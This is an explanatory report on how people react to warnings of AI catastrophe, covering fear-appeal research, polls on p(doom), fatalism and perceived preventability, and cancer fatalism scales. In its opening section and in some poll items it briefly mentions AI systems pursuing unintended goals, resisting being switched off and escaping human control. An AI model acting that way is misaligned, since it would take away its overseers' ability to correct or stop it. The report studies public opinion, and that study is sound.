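# Fatalism, avoidance and denial in response to warnings of AI catastrophe

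## What are the defensive reactions to a warning about AI catastrophe?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have repeatedly told the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or do harm on a comparable scale. They mainly warn that people might use AI to make weapons such as an engineered virus, or that AI systems might grow more capable than humans, pursue goals nobody meant to give them and resist being switched off. A public warning of this kind is an AI doom message. Some people who hear one take up the cause. Others resign themselves, stop listening, reject the claim or joke about it. Psychologists who study warnings about smoking, AIDS and cancer have long suspected that such reactions can be defences, which lower fear without reducing the danger. The reactions can also be sound judgements, and much of the difficulty in studying them is telling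 the two apart.

Three examples show the range of AI doom messages. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt to advanced AI development. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at nearly every mental task) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

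People who follow the debate often state their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. This estimate does not reliably predict how they will react. Two people may both put it at 30 percent, yet one joins a campaign and the other stops reading the news.

### Threat, efficacy and fear

The usual explanation for that difference comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation, most often about their health. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message sets off two processes at the same time. One is danger control, which he called "a problem-solving process". A person thinks about the threat and what might avert it, then acts on the result. The other is fear control, an emotional process in which the person attends to their own distress and tries to reduce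 it by avoidance and by efforts to "quiet internal signals" and "dull awareness of external danger" (quoted in Shen and Dillard's 2014 review, *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*). Leventhal thought the two processes were independent but could interfere with each other, and he expected the most frightened people to be the most likely to reject a message.

That left open when one process would dominate. In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model as an answer in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains its steps in plainer terms for people who write risk messages. In the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems low, they feel no fear and do not respond. If it seems serious, they go on to judge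 efficacy, or whether anything can be done. The model includes two types of efficacy: self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the recommended action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action would work. Later questions about AI also involve collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can deal with the threat.

Threat, in this model, settles how strongly people react, and efficacy settles in which direction. Someone who feels at risk of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy sunscreen. Someone who feels at risk and thinks it is too late will try not to think about skin cancer. Witte calls the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point, and she turned the comparison into a subtraction. Take a person's answers to questions about threat and about efficacy, standardise both so that they share a scale, and compute

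discriminating value = efficacy − threat.

A positive value should indicate danger control and a negative one fear control. In her worked example, which uses raw scores for simplicity, two people both score 22 on threat. The one who scores 7 on efficacy gets −15 and would be expected to react defensively, while the one who scores 23 gets +1 and would be expected to act. Her first test involved 40 students who had read an AIDS-prevention message. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes to condoms. They also had stronger intentions to use them, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. She described the results as preliminary.

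When a warning contains nothing about efficacy, Witte argues, readers fall back on past experience and existing beliefs. The 2023 statement on extinction, for example, named a danger and a priority but no measure. Authorities can make the same omission when trying to reassure people, as several European governments did after the Chernobyl accident when they told citizens that their countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a French poll near two nuclear power stations in which 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

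### Four reactions and their look-alikes

Suppose that four people, all invented, read the 2023 statement on the same morning.

Marta, a nurse, believes a warning about AI catastrophe. She decides that companies will build the AI whatever anyone does, and deletes her half-written letter to her member of parliament. This reaction is resignation, which means giving up on a threat one believes is real. It rests on fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come whatever people do. Fatalism is easily confused with a high p(doom), but asking for two probabilities instead of one can separate them. Someone who puts the risk at 60 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent under an enforced treaty has a high p(doom) and good reason to campaign. The 50-point gap is that person's perceived preventability. Marta says 60 percent in both cases. Someone who says 5 percent in both cases is just as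 fatalistic.

Daniel has two small children, and the sentence makes him feel sick. He mutes the word "AI" on his phone and leaves the room when the subject comes up. This is defensive avoidance, because he turns his attention away from the threat to escape the distress of thinking about it. His neighbour skips the same articles out of boredom. Witte's example of simple lack of interest is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities said that some 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, yet few people responded, because most thought the danger was slight or their own house was an exception, and so they had no fear to control. The neighbour would need convincing that there is a threat at all, whereas Daniel needs some reason to think that something can be done about it. The difference is also hard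 to measure. Witte concedes that asking people whether they are defensively avoiding something is awkward, "because if they are, they won't know it".

Sunil tells his friends that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing by companies with a product to sell. He has never looked at the arguments, and he accepted on far less evidence that AI will cure cancer, which he would like to be true. This is motivated disbelief, or denial: he rejects a claim because accepting it would be unwelcome, whatever the evidence. A computer scientist who has worked through the case for catastrophe and thinks one of its steps fails may say the same thing as Sunil, and the usual measures cannot distinguish the two. Witte measured denial of an AIDS message by asking students whether it was "exaggerated" or "overblown". *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a study of 16 focus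 groups, counted a response as fear control if the speaker denied that a warning was valid, argued against it or questioned the credibility of its source. Such rules work tolerably well where the warning is well established. Applied to AI, they would classify Sunil and the computer scientist alike, so a better test has to look at how people treat evidence rather than at what they conclude.

After reading a warning about AI catastrophe, Joanna posts that at least she won't have to finish her tax return, then thinks no more about it. Joking about a grave threat to oneself or one's group is gallows humour, and it becomes dismissive when it serves to close the subject. Witte's 1995 list of fear-control responses omits it, but later work on anti-smoking campaigns added it. Someone who does not find AI doom alarming might post the same joke with no fear to relieve. An activist who takes the threat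 seriously might also post it on the way to a protest. It is hard to tell from the joke alone how someone feels, so it is also hard to gauge public feeling by counting memes.

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Witte built her model on threats that one person can do something about, such as AIDS and radon, where using condoms or a test kit makes that person safer. Nobody can protect only themselves from an AI that kills everyone. Whatever remedy exists lies with governments and a handful of companies, so most people would be right to answer "hardly anything" to a self-efficacy question ("can you do anything about this?"). They may still have strong collective efficacy, the belief that people can make a difference by acting together. A woman may think that her own letter changes nothing but that a million letters would change a great deal. She would score as helpless on a questionnaire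 designed for sunscreen use.

Fear control and danger control are also harder to tell apart when only governments and companies can reduce a danger. Witte treats reactance, which is anger at whoever seems to be causing a threat, as a form of fear control. She gives the example of people who live next to a nuclear reactor, who may deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor, or "engage in reactance through angry protests". But protest is one of the few ways a private person can act on such a danger, so someone who marches on an AI company's headquarters fits both Witte's description of fear control and the ordinary meaning of danger control. Studies of AI warnings that use her categories unchanged will therefore classify some of the most engaged people as defensive.

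If people without efficacy information fall back on experience, they have only films and their general opinion of governments to go on, because AI catastrophe has no precedent. Witte's model predicts defensive reactions when people see a high threat and low efficacy. She matched this category to hazards that lay people both dread and poorly understand in Paul Slovic's research, such as radioactive waste and DNA technology, though she admitted that the match was imperfect. Advanced AI was not on Slovic's 1987 map of risks, but it fits his description of an unknown risk as new, unobservable and slow to show its harm.

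Expert disagreement is the biggest obstacle to identifying a dismissal of AI risk as defensive. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, had told the *Wall Street Journal* two months earlier that such fears were "complete B.S." When a smoker dismisses the risk of lung cancer, researchers can fairly ask what motive lies behind the error, because the smoker is wrong. Someone who dismisses the risk of AI extinction may also have a motive, but the dismissal is not evidence of one when eminent experts disagree about the risk.

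### The rival prediction

Many researchers doubt that fear makes people retreat at all, and expect it mostly to motivate them. Their largest body of evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 samples with some 27,000 participants. On average, people who saw the more frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended in their attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This effect is modest, putting the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43), but those without one still had a positive effect (0.21). *Appealing to Fear* found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

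This goes against the strong reading of Witte's model, on which a scary message without a remedy drives people away. It fits a weaker reading, on which the remedy merely adds to the effect. The strong reading requires a statistical interaction, in which more threat helps when efficacy is high and hurts when it is low. Witte wrote that much research had shown one. Shen and Dillard, reviewing the earlier meta-analyses, report that threat and efficacy each help separately but do not interact. Individual experiments do sometimes support Witte. In one of the larger pairs in Tannenbaum's collection, Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella found in 2009 that a threatening message with strong efficacy content raised intentions by 0.81 standard deviations, while one with weak efficacy content had no effect (−0.01). Even there, the message with weak efficacy content did not backfire.

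This may not fully carry over to AI. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, where most people already know of something they can do. Smokers who read a leaflet that doesn't mention quitting still know that quitting is possible. Silence about remedies may do more damage when readers don't already have one in mind. Saying nothing about remedies also differs from saying that they will fail, as Yudkowsky did in an April 2022 post that urged readers to help humanity "die with dignity". Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, coded silence and statements of ineffectiveness separately across 158 comparisons. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action is effective. Assurances that the audience could perform the action made no difference, and neither did statements that it is ineffective. If that holds for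 AI, it is good news for campaigners, because it is much easier to argue that a treaty would work than to persuade a reader that she has the power to secure one.

Shen and Dillard have a more basic objection to the reassuring averages, which is that nearly all of these experiments compare people with one another after a single message. Such comparisons can show that more frightened people were also more persuaded, but not what happens within one person as fear rises and then either subsides or persists, which is the sequence Witte's theory describes. A positive average could also hide a minority who gave up or stopped listening while everyone else became slightly more persuaded.

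If an AI doom message offers no credible remedy, Witte's account predicts that readers who find the threat convincing will be less willing to support action than people who never saw the message, and will report more avoidance and disbelief. The rival account predicts that these readers will be slightly more willing, and that a workable proposal would increase the gain. Researchers can test these predictions for AI directly by running survey experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts, provided they ask about preventability and avoidance as well as worry.

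## How many people think AI catastrophe cannot be prevented?

No major pollster seems to have counted the people who think AI catastrophe cannot be prevented. Since 2023 polling organisations, most of them American, have repeatedly asked the public how worried they are about AI ending humanity and how likely they think it is. They hardly ever ask whether anyone can prevent it, so researchers have to infer the number of fatalists from answers to other questions. Asking whether the spread of AI is inevitable does not measure the same thing, because people may think AI will spread but that its harms can be prevented.

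### Two people who both say 30 percent

Suppose a pollster asks two invented respondents, Inés and Tom, how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe, and both say 30 percent. Inés thinks the risk would fall to 5 percent if governments agreed on strict limits and enforced them. Tom thinks that limits would make no difference. What separates them is their perceived preventability, which can be written as a subtraction:

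perceived preventability = risk if people do not act − risk if they do.

Inés scores 30 − 5 = 25 points and Tom scores 30 − 30 = 0. The pollster recorded the same answer from both, although Tom is a fatalist and Inés is not.

Real answers are even harder to interpret, because a question about likelihood rarely tells people whether to assume that governments will act. Inés and Tom took it to mean "if things go on as they are". Ada puts the risk at 55 percent without action and 5 percent with it. She thinks action is as likely as not, so she averages the two and also says 30 percent, but her perceived preventability is 50 points. Her brother agrees with both of her estimates but is sure that regulators will act, so he says 5 percent. A pollster would conclude that he sees little danger, although he thinks catastrophe is more likely than not without action.

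Subtraction gives low scores to people who think the risk is small, even if they think it is wholly preventable. Someone who puts the risk at 4 percent and expects a treaty to remove it entirely scores only 4 points, far below Inés. Dividing the difference by the starting risk corrects for this. By that measure, Inés thinks action would remove five-sixths of the risk, the believer in the treaty thinks it would remove all of it, and Tom thinks it would remove none. People who put the risk at zero see nothing to prevent, and it would be a mistake to count them as fatalists.

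### Worry and likelihood

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since, with 52 percent again in June 2026. But the question is about daily life, and people who worry about AI in daily life are mostly not thinking of extinction. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships.

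Between 27 November and 3 December 2024, 36 percent of 1,110 American adults told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov later reported that the share had risen after March 2025. In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI and found that 41 percent were concerned and 45 percent were not.

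Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults from 23 to 27 October 2025 and asked how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". Twenty percent called "AI will destroy humanity" very likely and 34 percent called it somewhat likely, or 53 percent in total after rounding.

Seven months later, the figure was half as large in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference in samples does not explain the gap, since the figure among registered voters in the October poll was also 53 percent. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions also differed. The October question asked whether AI would "destroy" humanity, which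 can include a ruined civilisation with survivors, and it set no time limit. Yahoo/YouGov also offered no "not sure" option on this question. In the same survey, 13 percent chose that option when asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

An academic study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, seems to point the other way. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and the researchers concluded that extreme negative attitudes "are not the norm". *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) brought the study to a wider audience in March 2026, but the survey took place in June 2023, only weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

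Opinion on AI in general has not changed much since then. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. YouGov's figures suggest that concern about extinction has grown. The study also has limits besides its age. Nobody over 65 took part, and Guingrich and Graziano had half the participants chat with a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey, which may have influenced their answers.

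A larger problem is that Guingrich and Graziano called their items p(doom) statements, but the items ask about worry. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely in the distant future may not worry about it, and so could give a pessimistic answer to Yahoo/YouGov but report little worry to Guingrich and Graziano. So could a fatalist who has come to accept the prospect of catastrophe. The study is good evidence that few Americans were frightened in mid-2023, but it provides no evidence about how many thought nobody could change the outcome.

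### Is AI's spread inevitable?

Polls that use the word "inevitable" are hard to find. Bevan (2026), a columnist, wrote in *To AI or Not To AI?* that Americans see the expansion of AI "as all but inevitable", but he was interpreting answers to other questions. He cited an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of American adults said they expected to use AI tools more in future. People may expect this because they like the tools or because their employers insist, and neither reason implies that governments couldn't stop the most dangerous systems.

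The large academic surveys don't measure this belief either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists every AI question from two waves of a national panel, in February–March and June–July 2026. The questions cover regulation, data centres and AI's expected effects in 13 areas, from the economy to children's safety. None asks whether AI is unstoppable or whether nothing can be done.

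The closest measure is another of the five Yahoo/YouGov predictions, that AI will one day outgrow human control, which 63% thought likely. Some of those people are surely fatalists, but a person can also expect humans to lose control because she thinks governments will fail to take steps that would work.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent were content with the pace, 2 percent wanted it faster and 16 percent were unsure. The 63 percent evidently prefer a slower pace, but Pew did not ask whether they think one is possible.

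### Control and confidence

The survey questions closest to whether people think AI catastrophe can be prevented are about whether they feel in control of AI and whether they trust anyone to control it for them. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives. Kennedy and colleagues report that 57 percent said "not too much" or none, 30 percent said some, and 13 percent said a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent the year before. A year later Pew asked 3,488 adults the same kind of question about health care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, 53 percent reported little or no control, and 63 percent wanted more say.

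The Pew question is about everyday powerlessness. A patient cannot choose the software her hospital uses, and 46 percent in the 2026 survey did not know whether their care involved AI. That patient may still believe that an international treaty could prevent a catastrophe. In the terms of the previous section, the question measures something like self-efficacy, but collective efficacy is what matters for AI catastrophe.

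Fox News comes closer to asking this question when it polls voters on whether they are confident that the federal government can "properly regulate AI technology". *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 39 percent were confident in 2023 and 36 percent in January 2026, and concludes that doubt is growing. A three-point fall could be sampling noise in polls of the usual size. The level of doubt is more informative than the change, and Bevan reports that 63 percent lacked confidence in 2026. Trust in other institutions is also low. Voters in an NBC News poll of February–March 2026 did not trust either party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Gallup found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

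Americans, then, have little faith in the bodies that would have to prevent a catastrophe, but that does not necessarily make them fatalists. One voter may think that the federal government would regulate badly but that the courts or the states would do better. Another may expect officials to overregulate a useful industry. A third may think that strict rules would work but that Congress will never pass them. By the definition above, this third voter sees the catastrophe as highly preventable, though she may feel as hopeless as Tom. Pollsters could ask separately whether action would work and whether it will happen.

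In June 2025, Pew found that 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Of these, 17 percent, or about one in ten of all adults, cited concern about people's ability to control AI, unprompted, as a reason. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." His complaint is about timing, and he could reasonably be called a pessimist about politics. Pew grouped such answers with all other worries about control, so its figures cannot show how many respondents thought control was impossible in principle.

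### How questions inflate or hide fatalism

A poll asking people whether they agree that "nothing can be done to stop AI destroying humanity" would probably overstate how many believe it. Many respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, particularly on subjects they have thought little about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence.

The October 2025 poll shows a similar pattern, although its scale ran from "very likely" to "not likely at all". Between 53 and 64 percent of respondents thought each of its five predictions likely, even though some of the predictions seem to conflict. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have called both likely. An AI less intelligent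 than humans could in theory escape their control, but a quarter of the public probably did not have that in mind. They were more likely judging each statement by whether it sounded plausible.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, used agree/disagree statements in a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Nearly 70 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 52 percent agreed that it would have valuable unintended outcomes. Both can be true, so reporting only the first result would make the public seem much more pessimistic than it is. A survey that asks people whether they agree that nothing can be done should also ask whether they agree that governments could prevent a catastrophe or, better, make them choose between the two. The result in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*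 is stronger than it might seem, because the tendency to agree with survey statements would have pushed people towards the pessimistic ones, and most still rejected them.

Agree/disagree questions can hide fatalism too. In Eom's survey, 24 to 37 percent of respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" for each of five statements about whether creating AI is right or wrong. Some of them had no opinion, but others may have chosen the middle option because they felt resigned and thought their opinion made no difference. Statements that begin "I worry that" also miss people who have stopped worrying because they have given up.

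Only 6 percent of voters in *The Argument*'s poll named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off that list, and they made up 25 percent of all voters. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. Fatalism would produce the same pattern, because people who think politics cannot change the risk have little reason to make it a political priority. So would indifference to a remote event. The poll's two questions are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a third question about whether government could reduce the risk would have helped.

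Many people may not have a settled view on whether AI catastrophe can be prevented. Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in spring and about four months later in summer. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 on the expected impact of AI on the United States and 0.55 on whether to build data centres nearby, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The spring answers on AI's impact therefore account for only about 40 percent of the variation in the summer answers. Yet the share expecting a negative impact fell only from 42 to 39 percent, so a fair number of people must have moved in opposite directions. Answers about whether humanity can prevent its own extinction are unlikely to be more stable than answers about a nearby data centre.

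Some people may answer questions about AI out of party loyalty rather than considered opinion. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans, while the national total had barely changed. The party difference on extinction has also reversed. In a 2023 poll described in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, 70 percent of Donald Trump's voters and 60 percent of Joe Biden's said that AI threatened humanity. Republicans were also more pessimistic in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, by 57 percent to 48, but when YouGov asked about "a technology" in 2026, Democrats were more concerned, by 46 percent to 37. The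 change of wording may account for part of that reversal.

### Who is more fatalistic?

Without a survey question on whether AI catastrophe can be prevented, the best available approach is to compare people's pessimism about the outcome with their feeling of having no control. People who score high on both are the most likely to be fatalists. The two surveys in the table used slightly different age bands, and Pew's published breakdown does not include income.

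| Group | Think it likely that AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | Have little or no control over AI in their lives (Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 57% |
| Men | 48% | 57% |
| Women | 58% | 57% |
| Aged 18–29 | 45% | 42% |
| Aged 30–44 (Pew: 30–49) | 58% | 50% |
| Aged 45–64 (Pew: 50–64) | 59% | 61% |
| Aged 65 and over | 47% | 74% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 56% | – |
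| $50,000 to $100,000 | 57% | – |
| Over $100,000 | 46% | – |

Age makes the most difference to people's sense of control. Three-quarters of people over 65 feel they have little or no control, compared with two-fifths of those under 30, but the over-65s are less likely than the middle-aged to expect AI to destroy humanity. Both figures are high only among people in late middle age. Adults under 30 are the least likely of the four age groups to expect destruction or to feel powerless, but their opinion of AI has worsened quickly. Gallup found that 47 percent of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36 percent a year before, and that 41 percent had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly. People with such complaints may still believe strongly that things could be different.

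Women are ten percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to destroy humanity, but equally likely to feel powerless. Nearly equal shares of women and men, 62 and 63 percent, think humans will probably lose control of AI. So women seem more pessimistic than men about what would follow a loss of control, rather than more fatalistic. Other surveys also find a sex difference. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 403 Americans in October 2025, sex and spirituality were the only traits that predicted overall concern. Age, income and political views did not, and all the traits together explained only 8 percent of the differences between people.

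That finding fits poorly with the income gap in the table, though the study measured concern about 16 AI problems, from scams to superintelligence, and Yahoo/YouGov asked about only one. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April 2025 that 60 percent of Americans in households earning more than $200,000 a year thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, against 38 percent of all adults. Richer people may therefore be more hopeful about AI in general without being any surer that people could prevent a catastrophe. Education is the nearest indicator of income in Pew's data on control, but there the more educated group felt less in control. Sixty-two percent of people with postgraduate degrees felt they had little or no control, compared with 54 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school.

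Comparisons between countries are weaker still, and there is no basis yet for calling one nation more fatalistic about AI than another. *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* (Computing, 2026) reports a King's College London survey of 2,000 members of the British public. Women were gloomier than men, with 44 percent rejecting the idea that AI is positive for humanity and 18 percent accepting it. One in five of the public, and one in three university students, thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. These are questions about the likelihood of economic effects, and the American polls on extinction have no equivalent. Two-thirds of the British public still wanted the government to regulate AI companies closely, even if that slowed innovation.

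## Can the fatalism scales of cancer research be used for AI?

Cancer researchers have asked people about fatalism since the 1990s, so pollsters who want to count fatalists about AI have questionnaires they could copy. A few of the questions would work for AI with small changes, but the total scores would not, partly because cancer is a different kind of threat and partly because researchers have had trouble measuring fatalism as a single thing even for cancer.

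### What the questionnaires ask

Barbara Powe, an American nursing researcher, developed the best-known cancer fatalism scale, the Powe Fatalism Inventory, while studying why some older African Americans did not take a screening test for bowel cancer. People answer yes or no to 15 statements and get a point for each yes. The statements cover predetermination (some people are meant to get cancer), pessimism, the inevitability of death, and religiosity. One says that a person who is meant to get cancer "will get it no matter what they do". Another is "If someone has cancer, it is already too late to get treated." Emami, Ghahramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer*, gave the inventory to 152 women in Tabriz, Iran, whose scores averaged 5.16 and ranged from 0 to 15.

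Afaya, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel factors associated with clinical breast examination uptake among women*, used a shorter version in northern Ghana. Five of its 11 statements concern predetermination, three pessimism, two inevitable death and one religiosity, so nearly half the points depend on whether a woman believes in destiny.

The Health Information National Trends Survey, which the US government runs, has a looser set of items. The closest to fatalism is "There's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer." Respondents are also asked whether they agree that everything seems to cause cancer, that there is too much conflicting advice to know what to follow, and that "When I think about cancer, I automatically think about death." *Cancer Fatalism, Literacy, and Cancer Information Seeking in the American Public* reports the answers of 2,657 adults in 2013.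 Only 29 percent agreed that there was not much they could do, but 58 percent thought of death and 66 percent felt that everything causes cancer. Depending on the item chosen, a researcher could report that fatalists are a minority or a large majority of Americans. Only the first of these three items is about whether anything can be done. Someone who thinks of death when she thinks about cancer may go to every screening appointment for that reason.

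Xie, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Beliefs and Information Seeking in Patients With Cancer in Southwest China*, averaged five items from the American survey into one fatalism score for 285 patients. One of those items, "In adults, cancer is more common than heart disease", is a factual claim that people can get wrong without being fatalistic.

In *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish*, Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones (2014) tried to bring order to the many scales for fatalism. Esparza had earlier found 51 scales that researchers said measured it. He took 239 items from 29 of them and ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together. Five groups emerged: fatalism proper (events are fixed in advance), helplessness, luck, divine control, and internality (one's own actions decide one's life). The other 108 items, nearly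 half the total, fitted none of the groups. The three researchers then wrote new items, tested them on about 800 students in El Paso, Texas, and kept six for each group. One fatalism item is "If bad things happen, it is because they were meant to happen", and one helplessness item is "I feel that nothing I can do will change things".

### Is fatalism one thing?

Researchers judge a scale by its reliability and its validity. A reliable scale gives consistent results across its items and when the same person answers again later. A valid scale measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers usually measure agreement between items with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. They tend to accept values above 0.70, and most fatalism scales meet that standard.

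| Scale | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Powe inventory, Iran | 15 | 0.79 |
| Shortened Powe inventory, Ghana | 11 | 0.78 (an equivalent figure for yes/no items) |
| US survey items, China | 5 | 0.75 |
| Esparza: fatalism | 6 | 0.76 |
| Esparza: helplessness | 6 | 0.76 |
| Esparza: internality | 6 | 0.80 |
| Esparza: luck | 6 | 0.82 |
| Esparza: divine control | 6 | 0.92 |

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because alpha rises with the number of items. If a scale has k items and the average correlation between them is r, then approximately

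alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

A long questionnaire can look consistent even when its items are only weakly correlated. Fifteen items with an average correlation of 0.20 give a Cronbach's alpha of 15 × 0.20 / (1 + 14 × 0.20) ≈ 0.79, the same as the figure for the Powe inventory in Iran.

A high alpha also doesn't guarantee that a scale can distinguish between people. In *Adapting a religious health fatalism measure for use in Muslim populations*, eight items had an alpha of 0.79 among 58 women, but the women's average score on the full nine items was 32.5 out of 36 because nearly all of them agreed with nearly every item.

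The clearest evidence that fatalism is more than one thing comes from Britain. For *Cancer fear and fatalism among ethnic minority women in the United Kingdom*, Vrinten, Wardle and Marlow (2016) surveyed 720 women aged 30 to 60, 120 from each of six ethnic groups, and analysed the answers of the 668 who had never had cancer. They used two of Powe's items, one on predetermination and one saying it is already too late to get treated, and analysed them separately. The correlation between the two was 0.19, so either answer accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the other. By the formula above, a scale made of these two items would have an alpha of about 0.32.

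Answers to single questions are noisy, which lowers correlations, so the true correlation between the two beliefs may be somewhat higher than 0.19. But the beliefs also followed different patterns. Among the minority women, 56 percent of those with a fatalistic outlook on life in general thought cancer was predetermined, compared with 19 percent of the rest. That general outlook was not associated with thinking cancer incurable. Only 11 percent of African women thought cancer was predetermined, compared with half of Indian women, yet at least a quarter of each group thought that treatment always came too late.

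American studies also suggest that fatalism scales measure separate beliefs. Keller, Toriola and Schneider (2024), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Powe Fatalism Inventory*, gave all 15 items to 400 women aged 50 to 64 and found that the items formed two groups, predetermination and pessimism, each with an alpha of 0.89. *Fatalism Revisited* (2015) tested the inventory on African American women with breast cancer and found that only the items on predetermination and God's will made a strong subscale. Those items leave out much of what researchers mean by fatalism. In the El Paso sample, fatalism and internality scores correlated at only −0.15, so many students must have believed both that what will be will be and that their own actions decide their lives.

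A fatalism scale for AI should not add together agreement with "it was always going to happen" and "it is too late now" as if both measured the same belief. Someone who thinks that AI catastrophe was preventable until about 2020 but no longer is would agree with the second statement and reject the first. A well-designed treaty proposal might change her mind more easily than that of someone who believes in destiny.

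Keller and colleagues also found that more fatalistic women were more afraid of breast cancer, with a correlation of 0.32, and took this as a sign that the inventory was valid. This result fits poorly with the idea that resignation is a way of quieting fear, but does not refute it. The fatalistic women might have been even more frightened if they had not given up, and a single survey cannot show whether this is so.

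### Do the scores predict what people do?

In Powe's original study, people with higher fatalism scores were less likely to take a test for hidden blood in the stool, an early sign of bowel cancer. *Fate and the clinic*, a review of this research by the anthropologist Perfetti, reports that the fatalism score was the only significant predictor when Powe compared it with age, income and education. Later studies linked fatalism with skipping cervical smears among Latina but not non-Hispanic white women, and with continuing to smoke after a cancer diagnosis. Vrinten and colleagues cite other studies that link it with lower rates of screening and, less certainly, with delay in seeing a doctor about symptoms.

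Other studies found little or no link between fatalism and screening. In Tabriz, 38 percent of the women had had a mammogram in the previous two years, and their Powe scores did not predict which ones. Self-efficacy did, with each extra point on a five-point scale multiplying the odds of a mammogram by about five. With 152 women, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of fatalism. Afaya and colleagues studied ten times as many women. They found that fatalism was associated with having had a breast examination, but after they adjusted for other factors, only fear of cancer and perceived barriers to screening, among these three, still were.

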